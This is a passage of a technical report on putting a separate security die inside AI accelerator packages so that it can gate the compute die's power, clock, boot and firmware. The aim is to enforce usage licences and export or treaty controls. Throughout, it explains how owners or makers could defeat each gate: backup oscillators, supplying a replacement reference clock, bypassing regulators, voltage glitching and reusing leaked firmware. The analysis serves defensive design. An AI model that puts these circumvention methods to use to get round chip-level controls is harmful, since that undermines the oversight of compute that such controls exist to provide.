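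| supplies one small rail | Physical dependence, if there is no backup | Microseconds to tens of microseconds | About 1 W for a 5 W rail | A regulator on the compute die, or a thin wire from outside | Interface help, or built-in support to exclude a backup |
| controls switches inside the compute die | Logical obedience | About 0.1 microseconds | About 10 W | Circuits that bypass the switches | Built-in support |

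All four stop the die much faster than the millisecond that a tamper sensor takes to respond, so speed doesn't help much in choosing between them. The only delay after the gate closes comes from charge left in the capacitors. Ten of Empower's largest embedded capacitors, at 36.8 microfarads each, together with perhaps 170 microfarads on the die itself, hold enough charge to supply 1,250 amperes for about a third of a microsecond. The larger capacitors on a circuit board might last ten microseconds. Useful calculations end sooner, because logic starts making errors well before the voltage reaches zero.

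The compute die depends most on the security die when the security die **contains the main regulator**. If an attacker destroys the security die, the compute die gets no power unless it can be supplied through other metal connected to the core rail. Many packages have capacitors soldered to an outer surface, and an owner could connect a power supply to the rail through their contacts. Even a fifth of the normal current might run the die slowly, which could be worthwhile across thousands of chips. Embedding the capacitors in the package removes those contacts, although the manufacturer may have others for testing. The compute die's designer would also have to help control the regulator. Zahner and colleagues note that the designers of a chip with a regulator in its package have to include the regulator's control system in their own design.

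**Commanding a separate regulator** avoids the heat and area of gating power on the security die. The compute die cannot run without the regulator, whatever the die's maker intended, but the control works only if the regulator follows the security die's commands. The regulator's maker could have added a way to ignore them, so inspectors would need to examine a second chip. A regulator is much easier to examine than a compute die because it has a simple job and small control circuits.

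The connection between the two chips needs protection as well. If the regulator turns on whenever one wire has a voltage on it, an attacker can apply that voltage from elsewhere. The regulator should instead require a fresh, authenticated message from the security die every few milliseconds and turn off when the messages stop. Adding this check to an existing product needs the regulator maker's cooperation but no change to the compute die. If the regulators are on the circuit board, an owner could still bypass both the check and the security die by replacing the regulators, so the arrangement depends heavily on the industry's move towards integrated voltage regulators (IVRs).

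**Supplying one small rail** may be possible sooner. Some of the compute die's separate rails, such as the one for the circuits that generate its fast clock, use only a few watts. A 5-ampere rail needs less than 1 square millimetre at the best published density and 50 at the worst in the table, either of which could fit on a small security die. However, the low current also makes the supply easier for an attacker to replace. Delivering 1,250 amperes takes heavy copper, but 5 amperes takes only a thin wire, which could connect to any exposed point on the same rail.

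Large chips also often contain small regulators that make one voltage from another. The compute die might use one to make the missing supply from its main rail, either as an ordinary feature or because its maker planned to cheat. A laboratory test that cuts the supply to one sample would show whether it stops under normal conditions, but could not rule out a hidden backup that turns on later. The designer would have to choose a rail to gate that no other supply on the die could feed, such as one that needs a higher voltage than the rest, and show inspectors why no circuit on the die could raise another rail to that level.

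The security die could control **switches inside the compute die**. Many processors already have rows of wide transistors between the main supply and each block of logic, and turn them off to save power while the block is idle. If these transistors drop 1% of a 0.8-volt supply, or 8 millivolts, they produce 10 watts of heat at 1,250 amperes. Cutting power here stops the logic fastest because only the capacitors on the die can keep it running afterward.

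But the switches and their control wires are part of the compute die, which the gate is supposed to restrain. The compute die's maker could leave one block permanently connected or add a second control signal. The security die could instead drive the transistors directly, through its own wires and at a voltage higher than the core rail, so that no stop signal passes through the compute die's logic. That would leave fewer ways to cheat, but the compute die could still make the same control voltage from the other, higher-voltage supplies it usually has.

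Of the four options, commanding an in-package regulator looks the most promising if regulators do move into accelerators, since the compute die would depend heavily on the regulator and the security die could be small. Until then, controlling a small rail is the only option that could work with something like today's supply arrangement. Its value depends on ruling out backup supplies, which the compute die's maker is best placed to hide.

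A power gate can also measure how much the chip is used. A 24-hour usage allowance at a constant 1,000 watts would be 24 kilowatt-hours, and a chip that idled would use its allowance more slowly. A security die that contains the regulator can measure this energy itself, while one that only sends commands to the regulator has to rely on the regulator's readings.

### How a power gate could damage the chip

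The compute die needs a nearly constant voltage even when its demand changes abruptly. Zahner and colleagues report that a GPU's current can rise by 2,000 amperes per microsecond or more as it goes from idle to full load, and that designers usually allow the voltage to move only 5% to 10% from its target. At that rate, demand rises by 1,250 amperes in about 0.6 microseconds, less than one cycle of a typical board regulator, so capacitors have to supply the extra current until the regulator responds. Supplying 1,250 amperes for a microsecond with a drop of no more than 0.08 volts takes about 16 millifarads of capacitance, far more than fits in a package. An IVR that switched a hundred million times a second and reacted within one cycle would need only a hundredth of that capacitance, which five of Empower's largest capacitors could provide.

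These limits leave little room for a gate in the main current path. To keep a 1,250-ampere step within a 5% band, the total resistance and its high-frequency equivalent must stay below about 32 microohms. A switch that loses 1% of the voltage uses a fifth of that allowance. Moving the switch farther from the die to make room for it could do more harm than the switch's own resistance, because the longer path slows the response. A gate that works during steady operation could still make the chip miscalculate when a large job begins.

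#### Stopping and starting in the wrong order

When a gate cuts power, the rails must shut down in the reverse of their fixed start-up order. Removing the core voltage while the HBM and the chip's link drivers still have power may do no harm once, but the resulting stray current can cause a short circuit inside the die or wear it out over many stops. Chips that turn off their own blocks have isolation cells between those blocks and their neighbours, but a compute die may not have such cells around its entire core.

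The security die could avoid most of this by signaling the server to shut down normally and cutting the power only after a deadline. Ten milliseconds might be enough to turn off the rails in order, but saving a training run would take much longer. When the allowance is running out on schedule, the security die can warn the server an hour ahead. When a tamper sensor triggers the gate, the security die should cut the power at once, despite the risk of damage.

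If every licence in a 100-megawatt data centre expired in the same second, the site would drop most of its load at once, which could disturb the local grid. Staggering the expiry times over an hour would prevent this without giving any chip a larger allowance.

#### Too much voltage

A faulty regulator can destroy the die it supplies. If the upper switch of a board regulator fails in the closed position, 12 volts can reach logic designed for 0.8 volts. If the same failure occurs in an IVR fed at 1.8 volts, the logic receives more than twice its intended voltage. Zahner and colleagues report that power transistors in modern chip processes are rated for only about 1 volt, and logic transistors are unlikely to tolerate much more.

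Smaller voltage increases do slower damage. A target of 1 volt instead of 0.8 raises the energy of each switching operation by 56%, so the die overheats unless its clock slows down, and prolonged use at that voltage shortens its life. An owner may not be able to tell this damage from ordinary failure. A hostile party that controlled the voltage command could therefore use the gate for sabotage while appearing only to enforce an agreement.

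The simplest protection against excess voltage is to let the security die control the regulator's enable input, which turns the supply on and off, but not its voltage. The compute die's maker can then keep control of the voltage, as it does today. This separation isn't possible if the security die contains the regulator. The regulator would then need a fixed upper limit that no command could change, and an independent monitor that disconnected the input if the voltage exceeded that limit. The compute die's maker should design the monitor, because it has the most to lose from a bad one. Each extra part can also cut the power by mistake.

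An attacker can also use voltage to attack the gate. Security researchers have shown on ordinary processors that manipulating voltage commands can cause calculation errors that defeat security features. Petrie considers a related attack, in which the owner disturbs the supply just as a circuit checks a licence, hoping that an error will make it accept an invalid one. His main defence is the number of checking circuits in his on-die design, which would force an attacker to cause the right error in thousands of places, but a single security die doesn't have that protection.

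Petrie's other suggestions would still help. The security die could vary the timing of its checks and include a detector that cancels the usage allowance when its supply is abnormal. It should also filter its own power separately from the compute die's, since a 1,250-ampere load step there might otherwise trigger the detector and stop a lawful owner's chip.

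## Gating the clock

A clock signal carries almost no power, so a security die could switch one off with a few transistors and no noticeable heat. This makes a clock gate much easier to build than a power gate, but also easier to defeat, because any die that has power can generate its own clock signal. No published design appears to use a separate security die to gate a compute die's clock. The closest is Petrie's, which puts its security blocks inside the compute die. The evidence below comes from clock chips, ordinary processors and GPUs running at reduced speed.

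### From a slow reference to a fast clock

A crystal oscillator is very steady but too slow to drive an accelerator's arithmetic units. A phase-locked loop on the compute die multiplies its frequency. Young (2005), in *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors*, an Intel lecture, shows a loop that turns 100 megahertz into 2 gigahertz, a factor of 20. It works as follows:

1. An oscillator on the die produces the fast clock. Its speed depends on a control voltage.
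2. A divider passes on one tick in every 20.
3. A detector compares the divided clock with the reference to find which one ticks first.
4. If the divided clock is late, the loop raises the control voltage and the oscillator speeds up. If it is early, the loop lowers the voltage.

Once the two sets of ticks line up, the oscillator is running at exactly 20 times the reference, and each cycle lasts 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Changing the divider to 15 would give 1.5 gigahertz. *PSEC6* (2026) describes a measurement chip with a larger factor, which multiplies a 160-megahertz reference by 64.

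A frequency-locked loop controls a clock's speed by counting its ticks, without aligning them to the reference's ticks. In one microsecond, a 100-megahertz reference ticks 100 times and a 2-gigahertz clock should tick 2,000 times, so the loop adjusts the oscillator until it counts 2,000. *Occamy* (2025) describes a research accelerator with HBM and two compute dies, each with separate frequency-locked loops for its processor cores, peripheral circuits and memory interface.

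Commercial accelerators usually receive several reference clocks. The Open Compute Project's *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75*, an accelerator-module standard backed by AMD, Intel and Meta, provides for a 100-megahertz clock for the PCIe link, a second 100-megahertz clock and an optional 156.25-megahertz clock. After catastrophic overheating, the server board should turn off all these clocks and also cut the power.

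### Three places for a clock gate

The security die could withhold the reference clock, generate the fast clock itself, or send commands to circuits inside the compute die that block or slow the clock. The times in the table are estimates, and the other entries are inferences from how clock circuits work.

| The security die... | Why the compute die stops | Time to stop | What could defeat it | Cooperation needed |
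|---|---|---|---|---|
| withholds the reference clock | Physical dependence, if the die has no other source of ticks | Microseconds, if it stops at all | A cheap oscillator, another reference input or an oscillator on the die | Interface help, and built-in support to exclude backups |
| supplies the fast clock | Physical dependence, on the same condition | Nanoseconds | An oscillator on the die, or a fast source wired into the package | Built-in support |
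| commands gating cells or frequency limits | Logical obedience | Nanoseconds for gating cells, up to milliseconds for frequency limits | A forged command, or circuits that ignore a real one | Interface help if the command already exists, otherwise built-in support |

The circuits for the last option already exist. A clock-gating cell is a small switch that keeps clock ticks from reaching one block of logic, and large chips contain many thousands of them to save power in idle blocks. Occamy's software operates some of its clock-gating cells by writing to registers. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) lists idleness, power caps and heat among the reasons its GPUs lower their own frequency. A security die would need a protected way to give the same commands, perhaps over a wire like the fast-throttle signal in the UCIe standard. But the compute die's maker would still design every circuit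 that carried them out.

### Why the fast clock is hard to supply from outside

A clock signal has to reach all parts of a die at nearly the same moment. The difference in arrival times is called skew, and it can shorten the time available for calculation. If each tick arrives 25 picoseconds earlier at a result's destination than at its source, a 500-picosecond cycle leaves only 475 picoseconds. Skew in the other direction can be worse, because new data may overwrite old data before the destination has stored it, and slowing the clock doesn't fix that error.

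Designers spread the clock through a branching tree of wires, often ending in a grid that covers the die. *Clock generation and distribution for the 130-nm Itanium® 2 processor* (Tam, Limaye and Desai, 2004) reports a skew of 24 picoseconds, or 3.6% of a cycle at 1.5 gigahertz, on a die of 374 square millimetres. A later Itanium measured 21.5 by 27.7 millimetres, about 70% of the largest die that a lithography machine can print. *Clock Distribution on a Dual-Core, Multi-Threaded Itanium®-Family Processor* (Mahoney, Fetzer and colleagues, 2005) describes how circuits kept its skew below 10 picoseconds by comparing the clock in different regions and correcting it during operation.

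If a security die at one edge of the compute die fed the clock in at many points, the signal would reach the far end of a 33-millimetre die at least 217 picoseconds after the near end, or 43% of a cycle. This is because a signal on an interposer can't travel faster than about 150 millimetres per nanosecond. Making all the wires equally long would remove most of the difference, but a 5% mismatch between them would still leave 11 picoseconds, more than the Itanium's total skew after correction. *A Surrogate Model for Variation-Aware Clock-Mesh Analysis and Design-Space Exploration* (2026) identifies this kind of variation in the wiring that feeds a clock grid as a dominant source of skew.

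Feeding the clock in at a single point avoids this problem, because the compute die's own network can then spread it as if it came from a loop on the die. Jitter, the random variation in when each tick arrives, remains a concern. If designers allowed it 1% of the cycle at 2 gigahertz, it could be no more than 5 picoseconds. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a review of processors that fill a whole silicon wafer, reports that sending a clock over long distances adds jitter and that nearby voltage regulators can add noise to it. The review describes one design in which a die at the edge makes a fast clock and the other dies pass it along, but only at up to 350 megahertz. A cycle at that speed lasts nearly six times as long as one at 2 gigahertz, so the same timing error takes up a much smaller share of it.

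Large chips also no longer run on a single fast clock. *Clock Distribution with Gradient TRIX* (2023) explains that the worst-case skew of a clock tree must grow in proportion to the chip's width, and that modern designs avoid this by dividing the chip into islands with separate clocks. envytools' *GF100+ clocks*, a reverse-engineered reference on older Nvidia GPUs, lists separate clock loops for the compute clusters, the network between them and the core logic. A security die would have to supply each island with a clock at the speed it needed at that moment.

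The islands may also have to change speed very quickly. When a block's voltage dips, its logic slows down, and a clock generator beside it can lengthen the next few cycles to match. In work with Nvidia, Kamakshi, Fojtik and colleagues estimated that dividing a chip into many small islands that adapt this way saves 78 millivolts of safety margin, equivalent to about 15% of its power. A signal from another die would arrive too late to make this adjustment. On a 1,000-watt die, losing the saving could add more heat than any of the power gates would, except one that carried the whole supply.

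### What happens when the reference disappears

Withholding the reference clock is the simplest gate, but it works only if the compute die then stops, and many phase-locked loops keep running. Without the reference, the detector receives only the divided clock, so the loop keeps lowering the control voltage and the oscillator slows to the lowest speed it can sustain. According to Intel, the loops in several families of its programmable chips behave this way, and the lowest speed is unspecified and varies from device to device. For an older family, Intel's *What is the behavior of the phase-locked loop (PLL) output clock(s)* gives a figure of 200 megahertz, and sometimes lower. A 2-gigahertz accelerator that slowed to 200 megahertz would keep a tenth of its arithmetic speed.

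Some loops hold their speed much better. Analog Devices' *What happens to the AD9510/11 clock outputs* explains that the user can disconnect the part of the loop that adjusts the control voltage, and the frequency then drifts only slowly. Engineers call this holdover. Texas Instruments' *LMK05028* (2018) clock chip enters holdover by itself when it loses its reference, and continues at its previous average frequency. These chips are for equipment that must keep working through a fault, but an accelerator's loops could easily do the same. Many modern loops store their setting as a number in a register, so if the reference stops and nothing updates the number, the oscillator may continue at its last speed.

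Other chips are designed to keep running when they lose their clock signal, because a sudden stop would be dangerous. A patent application from the late 1980s, *Integrated Circuit with Clock Generator Circuit*, gives the example of a microprocessor controlling a car engine. Its clock generator detects the loss of the crystal signal and switches the oscillator to a voltage generated on the chip. Motorola's manual for a family of microcontrollers describes a similar fallback, in which the loop tries to run without a reference. If that also fails, the system stops until someone resets it.

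Evidence that loops stop when they lose their reference is weaker. A support engineer, replying to M_Goto's *About the PLL frequency of Cyclone 10 LP* on Intel's user forum, wrote that the chip generates no clock without a reference. But in *How does a PLL behave when switching off the reference clock?*, LFrin, who used a related chip, observed that a slow clock continued. Losing the reference can also leave a loop in an unpredictable state. Microchip's *Reference Clock Disruptions* warns that the circuits in some of the company's communication links may get stuck in whatever state they were in.

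The closest evidence to an accelerator comes from Nvidia's Tegra K1, a 2014 chip for mobile devices. Its fast processor cores could take their clock from a free-running oscillator connected to the cores' own supply, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *NVIDIA Tegra124 DFLL FCPU clocksource*. A control circuit normally adjusts the supply voltage until the oscillator reaches a target frequency. Comments in the driver code, OpenBMC's *clk-dfll.c*, also describe a mode without this correction, in which the oscillator's speed depends on the voltage. An accelerator with this type of oscillator would probably keep computing at close to full speed after losing its reference clock.

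None of these sources describes Rubin or any other current AI accelerator, but they show that continuing to run is common enough that it isn't safe to assume an accelerator would stop.

#### What the designer would have to leave out

The gate would work only if the compute die had no free-running oscillator that could drive the arithmetic units, no holdover, and no switch to a backup clock. Every other timing signal entering the package would also have to be gated or isolated from the arithmetic units. These signals include the PCIe reference, the clocks used in factory testing, and the incoming data on high-speed links, from which receivers recover a clock. The envytools page *G80:GT215 clocks* lists both the crystal and the PCIe reference as bases for the other clocks in some older Nvidia GPUs, so withholding one might have left the chip with the other.

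The designer could also replace the oscillator with a circuit that makes a fast clock by delaying and combining copies of each incoming tick. This circuit would produce no clock without incoming ticks. The delays would have to match closely, which is easier when the multiplication factor is small. The security die could supply a 1 gigahertz reference, which the compute die would only have to double. This proposal is an inference from known clock circuits, and nobody appears to have tried it on an accelerator.

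Inspectors could not confirm that the maker had left out every backup clock. The simplest oscillator is a ring of inverters, which turn high signals low and low signals high. A ring of 25 inverters that each take 10 picoseconds to switch runs at 2 gigahertz and needs only about 50 transistors. Ordinary chips also contain such rings as sensors, so finding one would prove little. As with a small power rail, testing a sample could not rule out a hidden backup. A clock gate therefore suits cases where the parties trust the compute die's maker but not its owner, such as a licensing scheme for exported chips.

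### Replacing the reference

Even if the maker is honest, the owner can try to supply a new reference clock. A replacement core rail must supply more than a thousand amperes, but a reference clock needs only a few milliwatts and one pair of thin wires. SiTime's *NVIDIA DRIVE Orin Reference Design* shows ordinary oscillators for an Nvidia automotive board at 100 and 156.25 megahertz, the same frequencies that the Open Compute Project's standard lists.

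The replacement clock does not need very low jitter. Renesas' *PCIe Reference Clock Jitter Measurements for Gen5 and Beyond* (2020) gives a jitter limit of 0.15 picoseconds for the reference clock of a fifth-generation PCIe link. The arithmetic units could probably tolerate 5 picoseconds, and the owner could leave the PCIe link on its original clock.

The hard part for the owner is reaching the right contact. If the reference clock still enters through the bottom of the package, the owner can supply it from the circuit board without opening the package. To prevent this, the package would have to remove that route and generate the reference inside the security die. An attacker would then have to cut a wire on the interposer and connect another in its place. This might take a skilled engineer a long time on the first package, but little about the electrical task would slow the work on thousands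 of later ones.

### Slowing the die instead of stopping it

A clock gate can slow the compute die by a chosen amount, which a power gate does badly. This would suit proposals such as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), in which an expired licence could leave a chip running at reduced capacity.

How much a lower clock slows a job depends on the kind of work. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) explains that locking the core clock of an Nvidia GPU leaves the HBM at full speed. It also gives the usual rule that work limited by arithmetic slows with the clock, while work limited by memory does not. Suppose that at 2 gigahertz a training job keeps the arithmetic units constantly busy, while a text-generation job uses them 40% of the time and spends the rest waiting for memory. At 800 megahertz, training falls to 40% of its original speed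 and text generation barely slows. At 100 megahertz, training falls to 5% of its original speed and text generation to 12.5%.

*Characterizing LLM Inference Energy-Performance Tradeoffs across Workloads and GPU Scaling* (2025) tested five language models at seven frequencies between 180 and 2,842 megahertz and found that clock speed had little effect on text generation. In *KAIROS* (2026), lowering the clock from 1,680 to 900 megahertz had little effect on a system serving AI agents, but lowering it further reduced performance sharply. Requests arrived at a fixed rate in that experiment, so the GPUs may have had spare capacity. A mild limit can even help the owner. *PACER* (2026) reports that capping the frequency improved performance by 3% to 7% over the GPU's normal power management, because it prevented power spikes that would have forced the chip to slow down.

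A power cap is a less predictable way to lower the clock. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) capped Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin, while they answered one request at a time. Their speed stayed at about 48 tokens (pieces of words) per second at caps from 600 down to 400 watts, then fell by a factor of 3.1 at 300 watts. A security die that sets the frequency directly can at least guarantee a maximum rate of arithmetic.

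The frequency settings on existing GPUs don't go low enough for enforcement. *GreenLLM* (2025) gives a range of 210 to 1,410 megahertz for Nvidia's A100, so the lowest setting is still 15% of the maximum. Clock-gating cells can slow a chip further by letting through one tick in every 100. The 2-gigahertz chip would then run at an effective 20 megahertz, and the two jobs would fall to 1% and 2.5% of full speed. Slowing the reference clock would be less reliable, because the owner might raise the clock multiplier to compensate.

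Slowing only the arithmetic units also preserves the owner's work. Registers and on-chip memory keep their contents without a clock as long as they have power, but HBM loses its data within a fraction of a second unless a controller refreshes it. A gate that stopped every clock on the die would therefore erase the model unless the HBM had first started refreshing itself. If the gate slows only the arithmetic units, the memory controller keeps working and the server can copy the data out at nearly normal speed. At 100 gigabytes per second, copying Rubin's 288 gigabytes would take about three seconds. Lowering the speed in steps also avoids a sudden drop in current, which could push the supply voltage too high.

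Slowing a chip by mistake can still disrupt a large training run. The chips exchange results after every step, so the whole run waits for the slowest one. A single accelerator at 1% speed could nearly halt thousands of others until the operator replaced it, although the run would not have to restart from its last checkpoint.

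## Gating boot, firmware and management signals

A compute die with power and a clock still does nothing useful until its firmware has set it up. A security die could keep it idle by holding it in reset or by withholding the firmware or the key that unlocks the firmware. It could also stop a working die by sending its running firmware a stop command. These gates carry only small signals, so they add almost no heat, and commercial hardware already contains versions of most of them. But they are easier to defeat than a power gate, because an attacker can copy firmware and a running die no longer needs the firmware image.

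### How secure boot works

Secure boot makes a chip run only the firmware that a particular key holder has approved. The holder signs each release with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. A typical sequence has six steps:

1. At the factory, the chip's maker fixes the boot ROM in the silicon, along with the public key or a short fingerprint of it. The key goes in the ROM or in fuses, which are memory cells that accept data only once.
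2. For each firmware release, the maker calculates a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it.
3. When the reset signal lifts, the boot ROM copies the firmware image into memory inside the chip, where nobody outside can alter it after the check.
4. The boot ROM recalculates the hash and checks the signature.
5. The boot ROM compares the image's version number with a rollback counter on the chip and rejects any version below it.
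6. If every check succeeds, the first stage of firmware runs. It checks and starts the next stage in the same way, until the full firmware is running.

The rollback counter stops a chip from going back to older firmware that is flawed but still validly signed. Suppose version 7 contains a mistake that lets an owner skip a licence check, and the maker fixes it in version 8. Version 7 still has a genuine signature, but the chip permanently rejects it once the counter reaches 8. A chip whose owner never installs version 8 still accepts version 7. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, warns that owners of such chips could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely. He suggests that each chip send a signed report showing that its counter has moved.

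A signature shows who approved the firmware, not what the firmware does. If the firmware includes a licence check, whoever can sign firmware can also sign a version without the check.

An attacker can also make a chip accept replaced firmware by disturbing its supply voltage at the right moment. Petrie and Aarne call this the most common physical attack on secure boot. Designers can defend against it by having the chip repeat the signature check and compare the results.

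### How an Nvidia GPU starts

Nvidia leaves many details of its boot process undocumented. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it for the H100, a GPU two generations older than Rubin, by modifying Nvidia's open-source driver and recording its exchanges with the chip. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* gives a similar sequence for the H100's generation, Hopper, and for its successor, Blackwell:

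1. On boards that have one, a separate controller made by Microchip checks the firmware of the GPU's own security processor, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP).
2. The FSP starts from its boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power, without help from the server's CPU, and its boot ROM checks the same firmware again.
3. The driver on the server puts two more firmware images in ordinary server memory. It sends the FSP the address of the first, with a hash, a public key and a signature.
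4. The FSP copies the first image into the GPU, checks its signature and runs it.
5. That program copies and checks the second image, which is the main management firmware, and starts it on the GPU System Processor. This is the small processor that can reach everything on the GPU.

The public key in step 3 arrives with the image, so the FSP presumably compares it with a fingerprint fixed in the chip. Otherwise an attacker could send a key of their own.

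The Microchip controller, a small chip from a company other than Nvidia, is the closest commercial precedent for a security die that gates boot. It authenticates the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU boot, according to Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes. But it protects Nvidia's control over the firmware, and these accounts describe no way for it to stop a GPU that is already running.

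An owner also already has the images from step 3, because Nvidia normally bundles them with its drivers. The signature stops the owner from changing the images but not from copying them. A security die that withheld them would achieve nothing unless Nvidia changed how it distributes firmware and moved the rollback counter past every public version.

The boot sequence also changes between generations. Ampere, the generation before Hopper, booted in several stages on a different processor, and Hopper replaced those stages with one exchange of messages. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver that Blackwell can start its main management processor by another route. A gate that intercepted one step might need a new design for each generation.

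### What a security die can do at boot

The table compares the options. Its entries are inferences from how chips boot.

| The security die... | Can it stop a die that is already running? | What could defeat it | Cooperation needed | Whose key decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds the reset line | Yes, probably within microseconds | Forcing the line to its "run" level, or circuits that ignore it | Package access if the line enters the die from outside, plus interface help with timing | The authoriser's |
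| stores and releases the firmware image | No | A leaked copy from another source | Interface help, and built-in support to remove other loading routes | The maker's for the image, the authoriser's for its release |
| releases a decryption key | No | A leaked key or a decrypted image | Built-in support, unless the boot ROM already accepts encrypted images | The authoriser's, and that of anyone else with a copy of the decryption key |
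| measures firmware and reports on it | No, but the authoriser can refuse the next licence | A compute die that runs different code from the code it reported | Interface help | The maker's, which vouches for the chip and its firmware |
| boots first and starts the other dies | Only if it also controls reset or power | A compute die that can start alone | Built-in support | That of whoever signs the security die's firmware |
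| sends messages to firmware that checks for them | Yes, if the firmware obeys | Flawed or replaced firmware | Interface help, since the maker must write and sign the firmware | The maker's, which outranks the authoriser's |

All six options rely mainly on logical obedience, because the compute die's maker decides what happens when a reset signal, an image or a message doesn't arrive. Even a die that appears to need outside firmware could have a small hidden program in its ROM.

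**Holding reset** is the only option that can stop a running die without help from its firmware. The line should rest at its reset level unless the security die drives it to "run", so that destroying the security die leaves the compute die stopped. The signal is still easy to forge, since an attacker who reaches the wire only has to hold it at one voltage. A reset can also interrupt HBM refresh and destroy the owner's data, so the security die should warn the server beforehand. The H100 already has a reset that protects the owner's privacy by deleting the temporary encryption keys and wiping the memory before the server can see it.

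The security die could store the compute die's firmware image, taking over some of the work that a flash memory chip on the circuit board does now. Releasing a decryption key instead would need less storage, because the key would be only 32 bytes and the encrypted image could sit anywhere. In both cases, the compute die must have no other way to obtain usable firmware.

Measuring firmware means recording a hash of each piece before it runs. The chip can then attest to its state by signing a report of these hashes and sending it to someone who wants proof. Each H100 has a unique secret key in its fuses. During boot, the GPU combines a fused secret with its firmware's measurements to derive the key that signs the report, so different firmware yields a different signing key. The report contains 64 measurement records, which the recipient compares with a list of approved values.

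An authoriser could demand a GPU attestation report before granting each licence. But Nvidia's certificates establish the GPU's identity, and an Nvidia service supplies the approved values, so a rival state would have to trust Nvidia. A security die could measure the firmware image independently if the image passed through it, but it could not confirm that the compute die then ran that image.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

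A security die that boots before everything else in the package needs its own root of trust, and two open projects provide much of the design. Of the two, OpenTitan is closer to what a treaty would need because it includes a version for a separate chip, with its own processor and random number generator. Google and its partners announced the project in 2019, and the non-profit lowRISC manages it. The partners announced commercially available chips in 2024, and in early 2025 Google said fabrication of production chips had begun.

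Caliptra is a circuit block that chip makers build into their own processors. Microsoft established it in 2022 with AMD, Google and Nvidia, and reports broad adoption since its first release. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware group that hosts Caliptra, dates the first specification to March 2024 and the second to July 2025. The group released the circuit design for version 2.1 in October 2025, with digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. Quantum resistance matters for a security die because a public key in ROM has to last as long as the chip.

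CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists talks for mid-October 2026 on the next version of Caliptra, 2.2. They cover its USB connection, which will give a server another way to load a chip's firmware at boot, and wider testing of components such as the random number generator. Another group is preparing a standard way for Caliptra to distribute keys to other blocks on a chip, including those that encrypt memory.

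In Caliptra's basic form, the chip around it must measure its own code, and Caliptra only stores those measurements and reports them with a signature, according to CHIPS Alliance. A dishonest chip could submit measurements of one program and run another. The larger form, called the subsystem, also protects firmware updates and recovery, but it is still part of a die that outsiders cannot inspect. Putting Caliptra in the compute die would therefore help parties that trust the die's maker. A separate security die could reuse the open design to serve parties that don't.

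Anyone can contribute to the project or attend its meetings, but the four founding companies settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). Any three of these American companies can therefore approve a change, and any two can block one. States that wanted to rely on the design would probably have to freeze an agreed version and audit it themselves.

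Using one security die across many products would spread the cost of that audit. *Security Helper Chiplets* (Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh, 2025) modelled the cost of putting security functions on a separate chiplet and found that this became cheaper than a single large chip once a company made more than six variants of a design. Its example starts with chips of 20 square millimetres, so the threshold may not hold for accelerators, which are far larger.

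### When firmware has already loaded or leaked

A security die that only withholds firmware cannot stop accelerators that have already started. Changes to an Nvidia GPU's stored settings have the same limitation because they take effect at a later boot.

A security die could force every accelerator to restart once a day. If restarting and reloading a model took ten minutes, this would take up about 0.7% of the accelerator's time. The servers in a large training run would have to save their work and restart together, since otherwise the run would stall each time a machine restarted. Resetting a die only when its allowance has run out would lose less time. Under that scheme, an attacker who has disabled the reset line can keep a running die going, but must still get past the firmware gate after any power cut.

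The firmware gate is more useful against smuggling, because a diverted accelerator usually arrives switched off and has to boot at least once in its new location.

Petrie and Aarne raise the other weakness, which is that every chip of one model normally runs the same image, so a single leak could unlock them all. An attacker with 10,000 packages would then spend a week on the first and copy a file to the rest, instead of spending 200 engineer-years unlocking them all.

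#### Keys for one chip or one boot

Giving each chip its own key can restore most of the difficulty of an attack. The factory would put a different key in each compute die, and the boot ROM would accept only an image encrypted and authenticated with that key. A decrypted image stolen from one chip would then be useless on another. This works only if the boot ROM rejects ordinary signed images, which existing chips accept, so the scheme needs built-in support. The factory's list of keys would also become a target, because anyone who stole it could prepare images for every chip.

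Licences that name a specific chip avoid the need for a secret list. The boot ROM could read the chip's identity from fuses and require a signature covering both the image and that identity. The ROM would need only a public key, but an attacker might still be able to change the identity.

A key can also be short-lived. If the compute die ran the authorisation loop at each boot, an owner could not reuse an old approval at the next restart. But the firmware itself would not expire, so an attacker who found a way to load a decrypted image without an approval could still run it.

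Petrie and Aarne also mention withholding the tuned coefficients that an accelerator needs to operate. These could differ between chips, so one chip's leaked coefficients might be useless on another. However, an attacker who obtained the tuning procedure could calculate new ones.

#### Firmware that checks licences

Instead of withholding firmware, the chip's maker could release firmware that stops when permission expires. Petrie designed this as an update for accelerators that already exist, using licences that contain a chip's identity, a licence number and a number of clock cycles. It works as follows:

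1. When the chip boots or uses up its allowance, the firmware looks for a licence in the chip's protected memory.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that its number is higher than any used before, that the allowance is reasonable and that the regulator signed it.
3. If no licence passes, the firmware reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, the firmware records its number as used, adds the allowance and lets the chip run.
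5. The firmware counts down clock cycles, and at zero it returns to step 1.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the maker's signature prevents the owner from replacing it. The maker could still replace it by signing another release. This arrangement suits export controls better than an agreement between rivals, because under export controls the maker answers to the government that issues the licences.

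The amount of protected memory limits how often licences can expire. If the chip records licences in one-time fuses, Petrie expects that tens or hundreds of spare bits may remain. If 100 bits remain and each licence uses one, Petrie's example licences, which last nearly six days each, would use them up in about 19 months. To cover five years, each licence would have to last 18 days, so an owner refused a new licence could keep using the chip for longer. In a later paper, Petrie estimates that daily licences over five years would need about 2,000 bits.

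A security die would remove this limit. It would check the licences itself, using random numbers instead of a record of past licences, and send the compute die's firmware a fresh authenticated message every second or so. The firmware would halt if the messages stopped. The delay from these messages would hardly affect performance. Aghanoury and colleagues simulated processors that waited for a separate security chiplet and concluded that frequent checks should stay on the main chip, while infrequent ones were good candidates for moving to the chiplet. The event they treated as infrequent, a program returning from a function, happens far more often than once a second.

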